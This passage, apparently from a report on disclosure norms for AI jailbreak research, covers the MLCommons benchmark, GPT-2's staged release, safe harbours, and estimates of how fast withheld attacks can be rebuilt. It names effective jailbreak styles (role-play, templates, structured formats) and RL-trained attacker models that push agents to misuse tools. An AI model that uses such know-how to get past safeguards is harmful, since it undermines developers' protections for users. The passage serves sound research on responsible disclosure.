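The precautions in the first version are incomplete because the requests came from a public set and the attacks from public sources, so a developer could train on both. This matters less than a leak of the test itself, because learning to resist every published jailbreak would make a model safer in a way that training on 264 fixed prompts would not. MLCommons plans to draw future requests from a private set.

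Secrecy also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. After running the tests, Maple and colleagues discovered that one attack had used Qwen2.5 7B to write its prompts. That model was also one of the eight they were testing, although they had meant to exclude any model that helped to build the attacks. They disclosed the overlap and worked out how much it could matter. If a share R of the model's answers to all eleven attacks was unsafe, and the affected attack succeeded every time, the average for the other ten is

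(11R − 1) / 10

which is lower than R by (1 − R)/10. With R at 30%, dropping the attack would lower the rate by at most seven percentage points. Maple and colleagues handled the mistake well, but readers know about it only because the people who made it said so. With public code, somebody else could have noticed the overlap and repeated the analysis without that attack.

### Publication norms since GPT-2

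AI researchers first argued widely about withholding a language model in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company released four versions over nine months, starting with the smallest (124 million parameters) in February and ending with the largest (1.5 billion) in November.

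OpenAI used the time to look for signs of misuse. Its staff monitored forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and four outside institutions studied the larger versions. Some forum users discussed misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to have little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Staff found no sign that anyone had started writing code to misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't observe governments or sophisticated criminals in the same way.

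By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a full-size model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy worked only if such models were hard to replicate. Solaiman and colleagues similarly wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer valid once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller one.

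The staged release met the condition for a worthwhile delay because OpenAI learned from it that the threat from unskilled users was less immediate than the company had feared.

A later staged release went less smoothly. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites the leak as an example of why staged releases need protection against leaks, and notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

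OpenAI had also contributed to early work on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. In 2021 the Partnership issued six recommendations. It asked researchers to describe the possible harmful consequences of their work, and research managers to review those consequences early and commend staff who raise them. It also asked conferences to consider such risks in peer review, with a separate process for the most worrying papers.

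Conferences had already begun to move in this direction. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, required a broader impact statement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist the following year. Its reviewers can also refer a paper for a separate ethics review. These rules make researchers write about harm but mostly let them decide whether to release their code, so they don't solve the problem Shevlane and Dafoe described, where each team publishes because it expects the others to.

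### Coordinated disclosure and safe harbours

Computer security has an international standard for coordinated disclosure, ISO 29147, but AI companies were slow to treat jailbreaks as security flaws. When OpenAI began paying outsiders for security bugs in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous topics.

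Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so researchers who tested closed models also risked losing their accounts or even being sued. Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed two safe harbours in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue people who do such research in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts for it.

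The problem affects large organisations too. MLCommons left closed models out of its first full version partly because their terms may prohibit adversarial testing, even though its research team included people from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes to receive the reports, and a central body to pass each report to every developer it might concern. The central body would be especially useful for jailbreaks. Some of the texts that GCG found worked on models from several companies, so telling only one developer would have left the others exposed.

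Safe harbours protect researchers who run tests, but don't settle how much those researchers should publish. Safe harbours also add little for open-weight models, which researchers can usually test on their own computers without permission. More formal guidance on what to publish may come soon from ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series of international standards on testing AI. The standard is still in preparation, and MLCommons joined other experts in advising on disclosure for it. If it adopts partial publication, the practice could become normal for jailbreak tests.

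### What researchers do in practice

Most researchers have not followed rules this systematic. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on attacking and defending language models. It classed 36% as functionally closed-source, which includes papers with a broken link or an empty code repository. About half had no discussion of ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure.

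Lent and colleagues recorded whether the code was available, not why it was missing, so the 36% doesn't show that researchers were being cautious. An empty repository looks more like neglect than a decision about safety. The absence of coordinated disclosure is also partly innocent, because many of the papers attacked old public models such as BERT, or small models that the researchers had trained themselves. The sample also leaves out papers posted online without peer review, including the original GCG paper, whose authors did warn four companies.

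The survey also shows that researchers disagree about whether their work carries risk. Some wrote that nobody could misuse the defences they proposed. Another team worried that attackers would study its defence to get around it. Nasr and colleagues later did this to twelve defences to test them.

More recent papers explain more fully why they release what they do. *Claudini* came with all its attacks and code, while Hagendorff and colleagues withheld the instructions that made their reasoning models effective attackers. Two other papers from 2026 fall between these approaches, and both withhold less than they seem to.

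In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had one language model try to jailbreak three others in conversations of up to ten rounds. He shared the attack prompts only with researchers who asked, because he thought the exact wording would help attackers more than science. He didn't notify the companies whose models he tested because the successful approaches, such as posing as an academic, were already well known. But he also announced the release of the attacking model, which he had trained to write jailbreak prompts, so anyone with the hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model could use it to generate new ones.

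In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model that persuades AI agents to misuse their tools. They planned to release the model, code and benchmark after talking to the affected companies. They published full transcripts of attacks on open-weight models but withheld the texts that worked on commercial services, to prevent their immediate use.

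The plan makes sense in terms of marginal uplift, even though a company can repair its own service and nobody can repair downloaded weights. A person running an open-weight model can already remove its refusals, so a transcript adds little, whereas a working text for a commercial service might be the only way in. The plan's weakness is that the trained attacker also worked on a commercial model it hadn't practised on, so someone who downloads it may be able to produce the unpublished texts.

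In both cases, anyone with the tool the researchers released can easily recreate the withheld prompts. MLCommons was more consistent, because it withheld both the code and the prompts.

### The case for openness

The Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 specialists in November 2024, produced one of the fullest defences of open AI safety work. François and colleagues argue that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can check a developer's claims, people who run a model can fix problems themselves, and communities with different languages and cultures can have a say in what counts as safe. More than 1,800 people signed an earlier open letter, coordinated by Mozilla and Columbia University, that called openness "an antidote not a poison".

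Part of their case is technical. Some standard measures of a safety filter require the probability it assigns to each answer. François and colleagues note that some closed services, including GPT-4's, didn't supply these probabilities, so outsiders couldn't calculate the measures. Controlling its own safety tools also protects a company from a supplier changing a model without warning. Several participants worked for organisations that benefit from openness, including Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, but these technical points are easy to verify.

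Barez and colleagues make a similar argument for interpretability. They accept that a published account of how a model refuses could help someone avoid triggering the refusal. They also advise researchers to work with developers before describing a deployed model's weaknesses, and sometimes to withhold the details. But they don't think the risk justifies restricting the field. They argue that open research has often strengthened both attack and defence, and that it exposes failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

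Their survey includes an example of why interpretability research needs outside checks. In 2023 researchers explained how small neural networks learn a type of algebra. A second team argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another. A third team later found gaps in both. If a mistaken explanation of how models refuse requests went unchallenged, a developer might build a safeguard on it.

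Restricting access also concentrates knowledge among people who already have connections. OpenAI's partners for GPT-2 were three universities and a research centre at a fourth institution, and each agreement took a long time to negotiate. Google DeepMind staff helped develop the MLCommons benchmark, and two of the eight models came from Google. A sceptical reader would want someone unconnected with MLCommons's members to check the results, though Google's involvement is not evidence of bias. A researcher like Owiredu-Ashley, who worked alone and without funding, might struggle to become an authorised reviewer.

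### The case for restriction

The argument for restriction starts from the fact that publication is permanent, as are many of the weaknesses it reveals. Maple and colleagues consider the danger greatest when an attack works on many models, one person can use it on a large scale, or it works on open-weight models that no central developer can patch. CISA's case for open security tools depends on patching, so it is weakest for open-weight models.

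Lent and colleagues discuss a thought experiment from computer security that resembles this situation. Researchers find a flaw in a medical implant, but the manufacturer has gone out of business and nobody can repair it. Publishing would tell patients about a danger they may be unable to do anything about, while keeping quiet would deny them the chance to decide for themselves. Companies that depend on a flawed open-weight model are in a better position than the patients because they can add filters or switch to another model, but only if somebody tells them about the flaw.

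The argument that released weights can't be patched applies fully to a new method of removing refusals, but less to the jailbreaks that MLCommons withheld. Anyone with a private copy of a model can use abliteration instead of a jailbreak. The withheld jailbreaks therefore matter mainly when another company runs the model as a service, and that company can screen requests and close accounts.

Withholding attacks can also do lasting harm. Without good public attacks, companies may build products on defences as weak as those that Nasr and colleagues broke, and replacing them later may be slow and expensive. A rule based only on the worst result of publishing leaves out this harm. Maple and colleagues partly allowed for it in their plans for the results on child sexual exploitation by giving weight to what defenders would lose.

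### How long withholding delays attackers

The few available measurements suggest that a withheld item stays out of reach for anything from minutes to months:

| What people couldn't download | How they got it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The largest GPT-2 model | A university group built its own | About six months after the announcement |
| Stable Diffusion's weights | Somebody leaked them | 12 days after the hosted release |
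| Ready-made code for a published jailbreak | AI agents rebuilt it | 28 minutes on average |

These cases differ too much to show a trend. Training a large model takes far more computing than programming a jailbreak, and the agents in the last row, from *Jailbreak Foundry*, could often consult the original code. Still, the comparison suggests that secrecy lasts longest when the missing item is expensive to make. Nellessen and Kachman's attacking model falls between a jailbreak program and a large language model in this respect. Training it took 156 hours on one type of data-centre processor. A small team could afford that, but it would first have to get the training method working.

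By this standard, the MLCommons attacks are easy to reproduce. At 28 minutes each, agents could rebuild twelve published jailbreaks in under six hours. An attacker wouldn't know which twelve to choose, but could rebuild 30 in 14 hours and test them. Testing one setting of each on 15 requests and three models, as MLCommons did when tuning its own attacks, would produce 1,350 answers to read or score automatically. A capable team could probably build a comparable collection within a few days.

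People without those skills would wait longer, perhaps until someone else posted a collection. They are also the people most likely to try a jailbreak once and give up. So withholding probably reduces the number of casual attackers for a while but hardly affects the determined ones.

Whether a short delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders do with it. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of the most widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. When attackers move that fast, a few weeks of private warning can be very valuable to a vendor that needs to prepare a fix. The developer of a closed model can use the time in much the same way.

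The developers of the eight models in the MLCommons study can improve only their next models, but the companies that offer the current models to customers can add filters against the most successful attacks. MLCommons has told these companies that role-play, templates and structured formats are the most effective attacks. To test a filter against the actual prompts, the companies would have to become authorised reviewers or rebuild the attacks themselves, as an attacker would.
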